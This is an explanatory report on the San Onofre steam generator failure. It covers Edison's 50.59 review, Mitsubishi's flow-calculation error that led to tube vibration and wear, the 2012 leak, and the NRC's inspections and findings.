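Edison wrote one engineering change package for each reactor. It dated the final Unit 2 package September 18, 2009, and described it as an earlier version with two corrections. Mitsubishi finished building Unit 2's generators in April 2008, the plant received them in February 2009, and installation began that September. The rule permits this timing because an owner only needs to reach its conclusion before making the change. But by September 2009, acting on an unfavorable conclusion would have been expensive for Edison.

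The plant's procedure followed NEI's guide. It also gave a Nuclear Oversight Board, which reported to plant management, the job of checking that evaluations were adequate.

In the screening, Edison first described the differences in design values, physical features and methods of evaluation. It then answered five screening questions to determine whether any of these differences needed a written evaluation. The overall result was "adverse", and Edison named three issues for evaluation, all concerning methods of evaluation.

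None of the physical changes went any further, so the extra tubes, the thinner walls, the new supports and the removal of the stay cylinder never had a written evaluation against the eight criteria described earlier. Edison evaluated only the three method issues against them. It answered "N/A" to criteria (i) to (vii), which apply to physical changes, and "no" to criterion (viii), with an explanation. It concluded that it could install the generators without a license amendment.

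The logic is consistent, because if none of the hardware changes is adverse, only the calculations remain, and only criterion (viii) applies to them. But this meant nobody had to explain in an evaluation why the new tubes would not be more likely to fail than the old ones, which is the question under criterion (ii). Any assurance the review gave on that point had to come from the screening.

After the plant had closed, two NRC branch chiefs with 50.59 experience reviewed the screening for the inspector general. They objected to unsupported general statements, such as the claim that the differences in material were "a vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear. They also cited guidance under which a change counts as adverse if the owner had to redo an analysis to show that the equipment still met its requirements. Edison had redone analyses in several areas, so on this reading parts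 of the replacement needed evaluations that Edison never wrote.

Those evaluations might well have reached the same conclusion. Edison would have based them on Mitsubishi's calculations, which did not predict the vibration that later damaged the tubes. But Edison would have had to explain its reasoning, including its reliance on those calculations.

The inspector general also found that Edison listed new values for the generators' major design parameters without saying whether each value was an input to a calculation or an element of a method. A reader of the package therefore cannot tell which criteria apply to each value.

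### The three issues, and the example of ABAQUS

The three issues covered five changes to engineers' calculation methods. The last three rows of the table belong to one issue, the analysis of how much a tube's wall could thin.

| What the engineers calculated | Original generators | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses in the steam generators | ANSYS program | ABAQUS program |
| Effect of an earthquake on the parts inside the reactor vessel | Method from one technical report | Method from another |
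| Loads on the tubes if a main steam line breaks | CEFLASH program | Manual calculation using the maximum pressure difference across the tube wall |
| Tube stresses if a reactor coolant pipe breaks | STRUDL program, then ANSYS | ANSYS alone |
| Combination of accident loads | Two pipe breaks as separate events, each with a design basis event | One combined "limiting event" |

The last change looks cautious, since adding loads together normally gives higher stresses than considering them one pair at a time. But one or both of the branch chiefs thought it appeared to be a new method, which would make it subject to the test for new methods even if its results were cautious.

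ANSYS and ABAQUS are computer programs for calculating stresses in structures. According to the safety analysis report, engineers had used ANSYS for the original generators, but Mitsubishi used ABAQUS for the new ones. Edison had to decide whether this switch changed an element of the existing method or replaced the method with another.

The 50.59 review treated the switch between programs as a changed element, which is acceptable if the results are essentially the same. It relied on sample problems that both programs had solved. In every case, the two programs' results were within 1 percent of the theoretical solution and of each other. This resembles NEI's example of the mainframe and the workstation.

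A replacement method needs prior NRC approval for the intended application, even if its results closely match the old method's. Edison did not mention whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS. In 2012, NRC inspectors decided that Edison should have applied this test instead of the one it used, which led to further argument about what counted as approval.

Edison's choice was understandable but weak. NEI defines a method as "the calculational framework used for evaluating behavior or response" of the plant. If the framework is the underlying theory of stress, then a program only applies that theory, and swapping one accurate program for another changes very little. But each program has its own models and ways of dividing a structure into pieces, so two programs that agree on sample problems may still disagree on a steam generator. One branch chief called ABAQUS an entirely new methodology and considered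 a discussion of NRC approval rudimentary.

Edison correctly classified the STRUDL change as a switch from one method to another but failed to say whether the NRC had approved the new method for this use.

Edison also quoted a sentence from NEI's guide that Dapas and colleagues later found potentially misleading. An owner could read it as permission to compare a revised method with any method the NRC has previously accepted, but the rule requires comparison with the method in the plant's own safety analysis report. Dapas and colleagues did not think the sentence had caused the faults in Edison's evaluation, or that correcting it would have exposed the engineering error. They also clarified that even a simple manual calculation is a method of evaluation, which is relevant to Edison's replacement of CEFLASH.

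### The method changes missing from the screening

Edison's screening omitted more method changes than it included. The inspector general compared the package with section 3.9 of the safety analysis report, "Mechanical Systems and Components", and found at least 14 method changes that Edison had not listed. A senior inspector who had worked on the 2012 investigation then went through the 41 computer codes in that section and concluded that Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of them.

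If a method is left off the list at this stage, nobody later has to classify the change as a new element or a new method, compare results, or look for an NRC approval.

In August 2014 the NRC's reactor regulation office told the inspector general that some of the 14 or 15 changes could plausibly have screened out, in which case they would not have needed a license amendment. For such changes, the office could not establish whether new codes had replaced the old ones or whether anyone had tested the new codes against known results for these generators. San Onofre had closed by then, and the NRC did not have the information on hand.

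The gap matters most for Edison's conclusion that no amendment was necessary, which covered the whole replacement even though the evaluation behind it addressed only the methods on the list. The evidence shows that the package was too incomplete to support this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was wrong.

### What the NRC did approve

Edison did need license amendments for two parts of the project, the revised criteria for inspecting and repairing steam generator tubes and the revised peak pressure expected inside the containment building after an accident. New steam generators can change that pressure because it depends partly on how much hot water and steam the plant's equipment can release. Edison applied on June 27, 2008, and the NRC approved the request on June 25, 2009, about three months before installation began at Unit 2.

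Edison had to request a license amendment because both sets of values were in the technical specifications. By 2012 the repair limit at San Onofre was 35 percent of the wall thickness, so a tube had to come out of service after losing about 0.015 inch of metal.

The NRC staff therefore reviewed how much wear the plant could tolerate in a tube. The amendments did not cover the design of the tube bundle, which would determine how quickly the tubes wore.

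The request for a narrow amendment took almost exactly a year, which fitted the project's schedule. A review of the whole design would probably have raised more questions and taken longer. Edison also applied two months after Mitsubishi had finished building the generators for Unit 2, so if the staff had objected to the design, Edison would have had to modify or replace finished equipment.

### The calculation that the review did not reach

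The error behind the leak was in Mitsubishi's model of how steam and water flow around the tubes at full power. The three issues that Edison evaluated did not include such a model. They dealt with stresses in the metal, the effects of an earthquake, and the loads on the tubes during accidents.

An important calculation can fall outside the review because criterion (viii) covers only departures from methods that the safety analysis report describes. Suppose two plants adopt the same new flow model, but only one plant's report explains how the original designers calculated the flow. Only that plant's owner must assess the model under criterion (viii), even though the danger to the tubes is the same at both plants.

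The NRC treated San Onofre like the second plant. Its 2012 inspectors recorded the adequacy of Mitsubishi's flow model as one unresolved item and the changes of method under 50.59 as another. The second item covered ABAQUS and the dropping of STRUDL, but not the flow model. The inspectors also concluded that Edison had appropriately reviewed the generators' major design changes, "based on" how the safety analysis report described the original generators. They already knew that the flow model was wrong, so its absence from the 50.59 item suggests that they did not think it had replaced any method described in that report.

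Gundersen disagreed and marked criterion (viii) as met for six of the eight design changes, each time because he considered Mitsubishi's flow code inadequate. But the criterion depends on whether a new method replaces one described in the safety analysis report and whether the NRC has approved it for that use, not on the method's quality. His argument would require evidence that the report described an earlier flow method, and his table cites no such evidence.

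The safety analysis report was also an unreliable baseline. The former deputy head of the NRC's Region IV told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that his staff had noticed many changes to the steam generators over 25 years that the report did not reflect. The region's former head said that much of the information behind a plant's license is not in the safety analysis report, so a 50.59 review may never cover it.

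This left the checking of the flow model to design control, which Edison and Mitsubishi had to complete before the 50.59 review began.

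## How the design error passed the checks and the tubes wore

Mitsubishi's engineers had to show that steam would not make the tubes vibrate dangerously. They used two computer programs that the company had developed. FIT-III calculated the speed and density of the mixture of steam and water moving past the tubes, and FIVATS used those numbers to calculate how close each tube was to violent vibration. The speeds from FIT-III were far too low, so FIVATS calculated a margin that did not exist.

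### Why steam can make a tube vibrate

Water boils as it rises between the tubes, and by the time it reaches the U-bends at the top of the bundle, nearly all of its volume is steam. Steam's share of the volume is called the void fraction. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the mixture speeds up as it boils. In the U-bends it also flows across the tubes instead of along them.

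Turbulence in any such flow shakes the tubes at random. This vibration usually stays small, although it can slowly wear the metal where a tube touches a support. Fluid-elastic instability can damage tubes much faster. When a tube moves, it changes the gaps between it and its neighbors, which changes the flow and therefore the forces on the tubes. At low flow speeds, damping (the loss of vibration energy to the surrounding fluid and to friction at the supports) removes energy as fast as the flow adds it. Above a critical speed, the flow adds more energy in each swing than damping removes, and the swings grow until the tubes hit something.

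Engineers usually estimate the critical speed with Connors' equation, which they named after the Westinghouse researcher H. J. Connors:

critical speed = K × f × √(2π × ζ × m ÷ ρ)

Here f is the tube's natural frequency, which is lower when the supports are farther apart. The tube's mass per unit length is m, its damping ratio is ζ, the density of the surrounding fluid is ρ, and K is a constant from experiments. The stability ratio is the actual flow speed in the gaps between the tubes divided by this critical speed. At a ratio of 0.5 the flow speed would have to double before the tube became unstable, and above 1 the engineer should expect instability.

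A higher void fraction means a drier mixture, which moves faster and damps the tubes less. Both effects raise the ratio. The mixture is also lighter, which lowers the ratio because a lighter fluid exerts less force on the tubes. The ratio is proportional to speed but only to the square root of density, so the dry, fast region at the top of a bundle is usually the most dangerous.

K and the damping ratio come from tests, and manufacturers choose different values. Mitsubishi used a K of 2.4 and damping of 1.5 percent, which are typical values from Appendix N to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for nuclear components. Mitsubishi did not test a mock-up of the San Onofre design. According to the NRC's 2012 inspection team, it relied on generally accepted data and on its own test rigs, which did not represent these generators specifically.

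### Out-of-plane and in-plane vibration

Each tube forms a U in a vertical plane. Smaller U's nest inside larger ones in the same plane to form a column, and the columns stand side by side. The anti-vibration bars run between the columns, so they stop a tube from swinging out of its plane toward the next column.

The bars do much less to stop a tube from moving within its plane, toward the larger or smaller U in its own column. The tube can slide along the flat face of the bar, and the main resistance is friction, which depends on how firmly the tube and the bar press together.

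Designers calculated only out-of-plane vibration. They believed that in-plane instability could occur only as a result of out-of-plane instability, and nobody had seen in-plane instability in an operating steam generator. The NRC found that this was the practice in designing all steam generators, including Mitsubishi's.

A 1983 article in the *Journal of Engineering for Power* had cast doubt on this assumption, calling for more research because flat bars might not adequately restrict in-plane motion. Westinghouse cited the article in an assessment for Edison after the leak.

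### The wrong gap

Mitsubishi developed the FIT-III program in 1978 for modifying Westinghouse steam generators, whose tubes stood in a square pattern. In 1992 its Takasago Research and Development Center modified the program for tubes in a triangular pattern, like those at San Onofre. This history comes from the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013), which followed an inspection of Mitsubishi in August 2013.

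Tubes in a triangular pattern have two kinds of gap between them. San Onofre's tubes were 0.75 inch across. The centers of nearest neighbors were 1.0 inch apart, leaving a 0.25-inch gap. Across the direction of flow, the centers were 1.73 inches apart, leaving a 0.98-inch gap. The ASME method uses the flow speed in the narrow gap, but after the 1992 modification FIT-III gave the speed in the wide one.

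Takasago ran FIT-III for each new design and sent the results to Mitsubishi's Steam Generator Design Section. The design section thought it was receiving narrow-gap speeds, so it entered them into FIVATS without converting them.

To get the speed in a gap, the ASME formula multiplies the speed the flow would have without the tubes by P ÷ (P − D), where P is the distance between tube centers and D is the tube diameter, 0.75 inch. With P at 1.0 inch, the multiplier is 1.0 ÷ 0.25, or 4. For the wide gap, with P at 1.73 inches, it is 1.73 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.77. Using the wide gap by mistake therefore gives a speed that is too low by a factor of about 2.3.

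Mitsubishi also told the NRC that its vibration analysis was cautious in two ways. It multiplied the average speeds from FIT-III by 1.5, and it assumed that one of the 12 points where the anti-vibration bars support a tube provided no support. The NRC team found that Mitsubishi's method needed the factor of 1.5 to match test data, so the factor added no safety margin.

All of Mitsubishi's triangular-pattern steam generators up to and including San Onofre's, at five nuclear plants, had the same error in their vibration calculations. Of the five plants, only San Onofre developed fluid-elastic instability, according to the NRC. The error made a design's margin look larger than it was, but the other designs evidently still had enough to avoid the instability.

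### FIT-III against ATHOS

After the leak, Mitsubishi, Westinghouse and the NRC each recalculated the flow with a version of ATHOS, a three-dimensional program developed in the 1980s by the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research organization. The French company AREVA used its own program, CAFCA4. The results were broadly similar, and all of them showed much worse flow conditions than FIT-III had.

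| At full power | FIT-III | ATHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest void fraction | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| Highest steam quality (steam's share of the mixture by mass) | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Highest effective speed at one outer tube | 2.5 meters per second | 5.2 (NRC), 5.6 (Mitsubishi) |

The share of liquid falls from 5 percent to 0.4 percent, leaving less than a tenth as much liquid to help damp the tubes, even though the two void fractions look close.

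For the outer tube in the table, correcting the FIT-III speed for the wrong gap gives about 5.7 meters per second, very close to Mitsubishi's ATHOS result. But the NRC put the general shortfall in FIT-III's U-bend speeds at a factor of 2.5 to 3. The wrong gap does not fully explain that shortfall, and Mitsubishi called the gap one of the factors.

The agreement between the later calculations is good evidence against FIT-III, although they were not fully independent. Three of the four groups used ATHOS and took their starting conditions from Mitsubishi's calculation of the generators' overall performance. The fourth used CAFCA4, which provides a more independent check. Westinghouse had also found good agreement between ATHOS and measurements from full-size steam generators in France and the United States.

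The best evidence comes from the damaged tubes. Published experiments suggest that instability in bundles of this type can start at flow speeds above about 6 meters per second. The NRC team's ATHOS model showed faster flow than that in a region of the U-bends where the steam-water mixture was almost all steam. That region closely matched the area where Unit 3's tubes had worn against each other.

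### One stability ratio, worked both ways

The highest stability ratio in Mitsubishi's design analysis was 0.54, with one support point inactive. This appears to mean that the flow could speed up by 85 percent before the tubes became unstable. Recalculating the ratio with flow values closer to those from ATHOS, instead of the FIT-III values, shows how much of that margin was real.

The tube's mass and frequency do not depend on the flow program, so the ratio changes only with speed, density and damping. The NRC reported that the actual speeds were 2.5 to 3 times those from FIT-III and that the density was 2.5 to 3 times lower. A speed 2.5 times higher multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and a density 2.5 times lower divides it by the square root of 2.5, about 1.58. Together, these changes multiply the ratio by 1.58, which gives 0.85. Using a factor of 3 for both gives 0.94.

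| | FIT-III | Corrected by 2.5 | Corrected by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, relative to FIT-III | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Density, relative to FIT-III | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Stability ratio at 1.5 percent damping | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Stability ratio at 1.0 percent damping | 0.66 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

FIT-III predicted a fluid that was too slow but also too dense, so its density error partly offset its speed error. Correcting both errors still removes nearly all of the margin. If drier steam reduced the damping from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, as assumed only for illustration in the last row, the ratio would rise above 1.

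This calculation is rough because it applies correction factors for the whole U-bend region to one tube. Its result is consistent with the NRC's finding that the FIT-III ratios were 20 to 40 percent lower than those based on ATHOS. The NRC also found that the corrected ratios of some tubes exceeded 1.0 under Mitsubishi's own assumption of one inactive support.

Those tubes would have failed Mitsubishi's own test for out-of-plane vibration, which required a ratio below 1. The company would then have had to change the design, even if nobody had thought about in-plane vibration. The new design might not have prevented the in-plane motion, however. More flat bars would have shortened the unsupported lengths of tube, but the tubes could still have slid between them without enough contact force.

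### The questions that Edison and the consultants asked

Edison had early reasons to check Mitsubishi's design work closely. It audited the company's quality assurance program in Kobe in November 2004, two months after awarding the contract. After a follow-up inspection in March 2005, Edison told Mitsubishi that its design control needed additional oversight. Audits in October 2005 and February 2006 found enough problems that Edison kept the extra oversight in place until May 2006.

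Edison's concerns about the steam flow date from the same period. The NRC's 2013 inspectors found letters, e-mails, meeting minutes and internal memoranda, from shortly after the contract award until 2006, that recorded concerns about void fraction, gap speed and the adequacy of the anti-vibration bars. These three factors together caused the instability. Edison staff repeatedly questioned, including in design review meetings, whether FIT-III was appropriate and whether its results were right.

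Mitsubishi responded to the doubts about gap speed by comparing the speeds with those in its other triangular-pattern generators. It had calculated those speeds with FIT-III too, so they contained the same error and the comparison could not reveal it. Mitsubishi did not compare the results with those for other generators of similar size.

Mitsubishi had also hired consultants with experience in designing large steam generators. They raised concerns about the use of FIT-III and about specific results, but Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of these concerns.

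Mitsubishi's designers knew the void fraction was high, even by FIT-III's figures. According to the company's root cause report, they studied several adjustments to the design, found that each had only a small effect, and concluded that the final design was adequate.

In 2008 Edison approved the two reports that contained the error, the vibration analysis on January 28 and the flow analysis on April 2. Both reports listed the 1.0-inch and 1.73-inch spacings, so a reader could have found the error by asking which spacing the FIT-III speeds referred to and checking the answer against the ASME code. By April 2, Mitsubishi was finishing the generators for Unit 2.

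Edison's specification required calculations of the margin to flow instability at up to 120 percent of the design steam flow. It also required the supplier to provide a new flow model or update the plant's ATHOS model. But it set no limit on the stability ratio, so Mitsubishi decided how much margin was enough.

Mitsubishi could also cite a 2002 report that compared FIT-III and ATHOS with measurements from CLOTAIRE, a French test program, and concluded that both matched them well. The NRC team had too little information to judge whether this comparison was valid, and was not convinced that Mitsubishi had adequately tested FIT-III. Even a good match would not have revealed the mistake, because the design section misinterpreted FIT-III's output.

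The retainer bars, thin bars that help hold the anti-vibration bars in place, went through a similar sequence. They were about 24 inches long, compared with 7 to 13 inches in other designs, and their natural frequency was about a fifth as high. Edison asked why Mitsubishi had not analyzed their vibration. Mitsubishi said the bars would not touch the tubes, and it plated the bars with extra chromium to reduce any wear. Edison accepted the answer without checking it independently. After the first operating cycle, retainer bars had worn six tubes in Unit 2, one of them through 90 percent of its wall.

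The evidence for the warnings is stronger than it first appeared. In July 2012 two NRC consultants, Ian Barnes and Hans Garkisch, found no sign that anyone had questioned the localized high void fraction, but they had worked from a limited set of documents and had trouble retrieving others. The inspectors who reported in 2013 had seen the letters and minutes.

Those records show that people doubted the results, but not that anyone found the error before the generators were running. Edison's engineers asked the right questions, but Edison kept accepting answers from the company whose work they were questioning. An independent ATHOS calculation during the design would have been a much stronger check, but Edison commissioned one only after the leak.

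### Where Edison and Mitsubishi differed

After the leak, Edison and Mitsubishi differed in emphasis but agreed on the cause: fast, dry steam and too little support within the plane of the U-bends had led to fluid-elastic instability, which made the tubes wear against each other. In its early list of possible causes, Edison ranked the change from the original generators' U-bend supports as "highly probable" and errors in the flow and vibration models as only "possible". Its completed evaluation named the steam conditions and the weak contact between tubes and support bars as causes.

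Mitsubishi stressed that no nuclear steam generator with U-shaped tubes had experienced in-plane instability, and that the gaps between tubes and bars met the specification. The first root cause in its report was a lack of requirements to ensure enough contact force. This fairly reflects what the industry knew, but it does not excuse using the wrong gap speeds, which violated the method Mitsubishi had adopted.

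### The leak and the worn tubes

There was one possible warning while Unit 3 was running. Sensors that detect loose parts in its steam generators recorded about 30 valid alarms between February 2011 and January 2012 that no temperature change could explain. Unit 2 had fewer. Edison's engineers noted the trend on January 20, 2012, and assigned someone to evaluate it. Westinghouse later judged the signals similar to those a generator makes when it expands or contracts with heat, so they may not have come from the tubes.

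At 3:05 p.m. on January 31, a radiation alarm alerted the control room that radioactive water was leaking into the secondary circuit. Operators estimated the leak at 75 gallons a day, half the limit in the plant's license, but found that the rate was rising each hour by more than 30 gallons a day. They began reducing power quickly at 4:10, shut down the reactor at 5:31 and isolated the leaking generator at 6:00. NRC radiation specialists later confirmed Edison's estimate of the public dose, about 0.00005 millirem.

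Inspectors then passed electrical probes through every tube in Unit 3. The leaking tube had a worn area about 30 inches long in its U-bend. Wear on the upper side of one tube tended to match wear on the lower side of the next larger one, which showed that the tubes had been striking each other within the plane of their U-bends. The NRC said nobody had seen this kind of wear before in a steam generator of this type.

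The counts in the table come from the NRC. Some tubes appear in more than one row.

| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in operation with the new generators | About 21 months | About 11 months |
| Tubes worn by other tubes | 2 | 326 |
| Tubes worn at anti-vibration bars | 1,399 | 1,767 |
| Tubes worn at support plates | 299 | 463 |
| Tubes worn at retainer bars | 6 | 4 |
| Tubes that failed pressure tests | 0 | 8 |

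In Unit 3, 326 tubes had tube-to-tube wear, and 202 of them had reached the plant's 35 percent repair limit. One tube had lost 99 percent of its wall at the deepest point without leaking.

In March 2012, AREVA pressurized 129 of Unit 3's most suspect tubes one at a time. Each had to withstand three times the normal pressure difference across its wall, or about 5,300 pounds per square inch after an adjustment for testing the tubes cold. Eight failed, all in the generator that had leaked. The leaking tube failed at 2,874 pounds per square inch, only about one and a half times the normal pressure difference.

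Three of the eight also leaked too much at the pressure a broken steam line would cause. The limit in that accident is 0.5 gallon per minute for a whole steam generator, and each of these tubes leaked about 4.5. The actual release was trivial, but the tests showed that several tubes had lost much of the strength they would have needed in an accident.

Unit 2 had been shut down for refueling since January 10, and its first inspection found no tube-to-tube wear. After the Unit 3 leak, Edison used a more sensitive probe on about 1,300 tubes in each Unit 2 generator and found two neighboring tubes with wear about 15 percent deep. They were in the same region of the bundle as the damage in Unit 3.

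### Why Unit 3 was worse

The two reactors' steam generators had the same design and nearly the same flow. Unit 3 ran about 4 degrees Fahrenheit hotter on the primary side, but the NRC's calculations showed that this had a negligible effect. If the steam pushed equally hard on the tubes in both units, the difference in wear must have come from how well the bars held the tubes.

Mitsubishi's explanation is that it had built Unit 3's generators more precisely. Small irregularities in Unit 2's bars and tubes pressed them together in many places, and the friction helped stop the tubes from sliding. Unit 3's more uniform parts pressed together with less force. Mitsubishi also thought that heat and flow pressure spread the top of the bundle slightly during operation, an effect it called "flowering", which could open more gaps.

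Mitsubishi's explanation fits the wear, but the measurements support it only partly. Barnes and Garkisch noted that the average gap at the outermost tubes was smaller in Unit 3 than in Unit 2, although one would expect larger gaps in a looser bundle. They also noted that electrical signals from the supports were nearly identical in two generators, one from each unit, that had worn very differently. The NRC's inspectors agreed that these measurements did not by themselves support Mitsubishi's explanation.

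In a later version of its analysis, Mitsubishi attributed most of the difference to the amount of twist in the anti-vibration bars, which made Unit 2's bundle tighter. The NRC stopped reviewing this question when Edison retired the plant. Looser support in Unit 3 is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence for how it came about is incomplete.

The NRC inspectors also considered whether a repair to Unit 3's generators had contributed to the wear. Welds at the bottom of both generators had cracked during factory testing, and the repair involved turning each vessel more than 300 additional times. The inspectors criticized Mitsubishi for not fully evaluating the repair's effects on the tubes, but they found no connection between the repair and the wear.

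Westinghouse proposed a different cause for the wear on the two tubes in Unit 2. If the tubes had been sliding in their plane, the wear marks at their anti-vibration bars would have extended beyond the width of the bars, but they did not. Westinghouse thought the tubes might have been too close together, so that ordinary vibration brought them into contact. Edison's root cause evaluation had not considered this possibility.

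### The violation

In September 2013 the NRC concluded that Edison had broken the design control rule, Criterion III of Appendix B. The rule requires an owner to verify that a design is adequate, for example through design reviews, alternative calculations or suitable tests. When Edison approved the vibration and flow analyses in 2008, nobody had checked that the numbers passed from FIT-III to FIVATS followed the ASME method.

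Mitsubishi had made the error, but Edison was responsible for the plant. Edison would have committed the same violation even with a license amendment for the whole replacement, because NRC approval does not relieve an owner of its duty to check the design. The finding also did not settle whether Edison had needed an amendment.

NRC inspectors rate findings by safety significance as green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious. They rated the Unit 2 finding green, meaning very low significance, because all of that unit's tubes had met the strength and leakage requirements. They treated it as a "noncited" violation, with no formal notice, after Edison entered it in its own system for correcting problems.

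The NRC gave the Unit 3 finding a preliminary rating of White, meaning low to moderate significance. The finding included an apparent violation of the tube-integrity requirements in the technical specifications. The NRC based the rating on a deliberately pessimistic risk calculation. For example, it assumed that the weakened tubes had been exposed to possible accidents for 172 days, and that any tube rupture that led to core damage would also cause a large early release of radioactivity.

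In an earlier, simpler estimate from 2012, the NRC team calculated that the damage raised the frequency of a large early release by about 4 in a million per year if a broken steam line would rupture the weakened tubes. Without tube ruptures from that accident, the estimate was about 0.2 in a million per year, from the greater chance that a tube would burst during normal operation. Edison expected a new calculation to show that a steam line break would not rupture the tubes if operators followed their emergency procedures.

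The NRC also issued a notice of nonconformance to Mitsubishi because its two design groups had no adequate procedure for checking what they passed to each other. The NRC found that Mitsubishi's corrections should prevent the same kind of error in future designs. When the NRC published its findings, Edison had not finished evaluating why its own design control had failed.

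## How the review was inspected, and whether a license amendment would have caught the error

The design control violation did not settle whether Edison had been right to install the generators without a license amendment. That is hard for an outsider to check, because the owner chooses which changes to list, classifies each one, and supplies the engineering behind its judgments. An inspector who checks only the listed changes can confirm that the owner judged them correctly and still miss the ones it left out.

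The NRC examined Edison's package in 2009, just before installation, and again in 2012, after the leak. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, then asked NRC officials whether San Onofre had needed an amendment and whether the amendment process could have exposed the problem. Its October 2014 report draws on interviews with 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees. Some interviewees were recalling events from at least four years earlier.

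### Three inspectors and 35 items

Every three years, a regional NRC team inspects how a plant uses 50.59. In 2009 the procedure for this inspection was four pages long. Inspectors had to look at 6 to 12 written evaluations, 12 to 25 changes that the owner had screened out, and 5 to 15 permanent modifications. The NRC allowed 172 to 212 hours for all of it.

Three Region IV inspectors did this inspection at San Onofre from August 24 to September 4, 2009. They reviewed 8 evaluations, 15 screened-out changes and 12 modifications. One of the evaluations was the package for Unit 2's new steam generators. Two of the inspectors had qualified about 14 months earlier, and the third was still qualifying.

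A mechanical inspector on about his second 50.59 inspection reviewed the steam generator package. He spent two to three days on it, compared with the five or six hours each item would have received if the time had been split evenly. He told the inspector general that the team had gone through the screening line by line and that he had asked Edison's engineers for the calculations behind their statements. He remembered discussing Edison's claim that the ABAQUS and ANSYS stress programs agreed within 1 percent, but nobody on the team was an expert in either program.

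He also said that, to find omissions, he would search every chapter of the safety analysis report for "steam generator" and compare the results with Edison's list. He did not recall looking at section 3.9, where the inspector general later found at least 14 changes of method that Edison had not listed. When the inspector general's staff pointed out some of these changes, he said that today he would immediately issue a violation if the owner could not justify the omissions.

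The team reported no significant findings. NRC inspection reports record problems but not favorable conclusions, so the report of November 5, 2009, listed the package by number without describing what the inspectors had checked in it. A reader could not tell how thorough the review had been. The NRC nevertheless relied partly on this inspection in March 2010, when it reported no significant findings about the design and planning of the Unit 2 replacement. Two later inspections covered Unit 3, but neither team chose its steam generators as a sample.

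One of the two branch chiefs who later reviewed the package said that in 2009 he would have had no reasonable assurance that it could pass an inspection. He would have told Edison that the documentation was inadequate, which might have given Edison time to improve it before installation. He could not tell from the documents whether the replacement had needed an amendment. The branch chiefs also wrote that the inspection had too few hours for a good review of such a package. Region IV's deputy administrator in 2014 pointed out that the 2009 team could question Edison's engineers, while the branch chiefs had only the paperwork. He still thought the violations the NRC found in 2012 showed that the 2009 team had not done a proper review.

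### What a sample can show

The NRC inspects by sampling, and its inspectors choose the items they think matter most. If San Onofre's two reactors matched the national average, Edison completed about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations every three years. On that estimate, the 2009 team looked at about one screening in 190 and one evaluation in four. That division is reasonable if owners send their risky changes to an evaluation, but an inspector is much less likely to see a change that the owner wrongly screened out.

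The steam generator package counted as one of the eight evaluations, but Edison had settled every question about the hardware in the screening. The inspector had to check hundreds of design details in a package that the sampling plan treated like any other item. Separate guidance for steam generator replacements allotted 350 hours, but the former deputy administrator of Region IV said that only about 60 went to design, including the 50.59 review. The rest covered work such as opening the containment building and testing it afterwards. He thought these inspections had become routine.

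NRC officials disagreed about how to interpret the national record. Inspectors had made 138 findings about 50.59 over 12 years, all of low safety significance. The former director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the headquarters office that handles license amendments, took this as evidence that owners were using the rule properly and that inspectors were catching mistakes. The NRC's deputy executive director for reactors noted that inspectors rarely found problems given how often owners used the process, and suspected that training might be a factor.

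A low number of findings could result from careful owners or from inspectors who miss things, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two. To check, experts could re-inspect a random selection of packages that had already passed. The inspector general re-inspected one such package and found many faults, but chose it because the plant had failed.

The NRC had another chance to notice the unlisted method changes. Owners must update the safety analysis report about every two years, and a project manager at headquarters is supposed to review each update within 90 days. San Onofre submitted six updates between 2001 and 2011, but the NRC could document only two reviews. The NRC's document desk rejected the April 2009 update, apparently because of its format, and a note in the files recorded a decision to wait for the 2011 update. The project manager finished reviewing that one in December 2012,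 almost a year after the leak.

He started from the license amendments and checked that the report reflected them, which could not reveal a change that Edison had made without an amendment. Project managers handled other plants' updates similarly. Of 21 updates that two headquarters branches had received since 2010, they reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Only two of the 21 reviews mentioned 50.59. They told the inspector general that the task had low priority.

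### The second look, after the leak

In March 2012, Region IV sent a seven-member team to investigate the leak. An inspector from the NRC's Region II office had the job of comparing the two units' generators, and the team leader later asked him to also examine the 50.59 review. By his account, the request came after a team member from the NRC's research office ran an independent model of the steam flow that did not match Edison's.

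The Region II inspector looked for the original flow method in the safety analysis report and did not find it. He concluded that Edison could not have departed from a method the report did not describe, so criterion (viii) did not apply. The faulty flow program therefore never became a 50.59 issue. Dapas and colleagues later explained that the safety analysis report contained little about the generators' design characteristics and acceptance criteria because manufacturers treat their design criteria as proprietary.

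A headquarters project manager who ran the NRC's 50.59 program reviewed the package in parallel. He worked off site, read the whole screening and evaluation, and sampled the supporting documents. He checked that the changes in Edison's evaluation appeared in the safety analysis report, but he did not check whether Edison had evaluated every change in the report, which would have exposed the missing methods. He agreed that Edison should have listed them, but said that doing so might not have led to an amendment.

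He raised concerns about the switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS and the dropping of STRUDL, because Edison had not said in either case whether the NRC had approved the new method. The team listed the two concerns together as one of the ten unresolved items in its July 2012 report.

A follow-up team closed the item on November 9, 2012. It found no violation involving STRUDL because Edison had used ANSYS to calculate tube stresses for both the old and new generators. It treated ABAQUS as a new method but concluded that Edison had not needed an amendment, because the NRC had approved the program at other plants "in similar applications". It cited Edison only for a minor record-keeping violation.

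### "Similar" or "intended"

The rule requires NRC approval "for the intended application" and does not mention similar applications. The follow-up inspector told the inspector general that nobody had performed exactly the same tube calculation, so the team looked for comparable uses of the program. He reasoned that "tubes are tubes and metal is metal". After the inspector general's staff went through the rule's wording with him, he said the inspection plan had probably been flawed.

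The team had relied on several research reports and on the safety analysis report of Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas. The research included studies of the damaged reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant and of welds at Wolf Creek. The acting head of reactor regulation said that such research did not amount to NRC approval, even when the NRC had paid for it.

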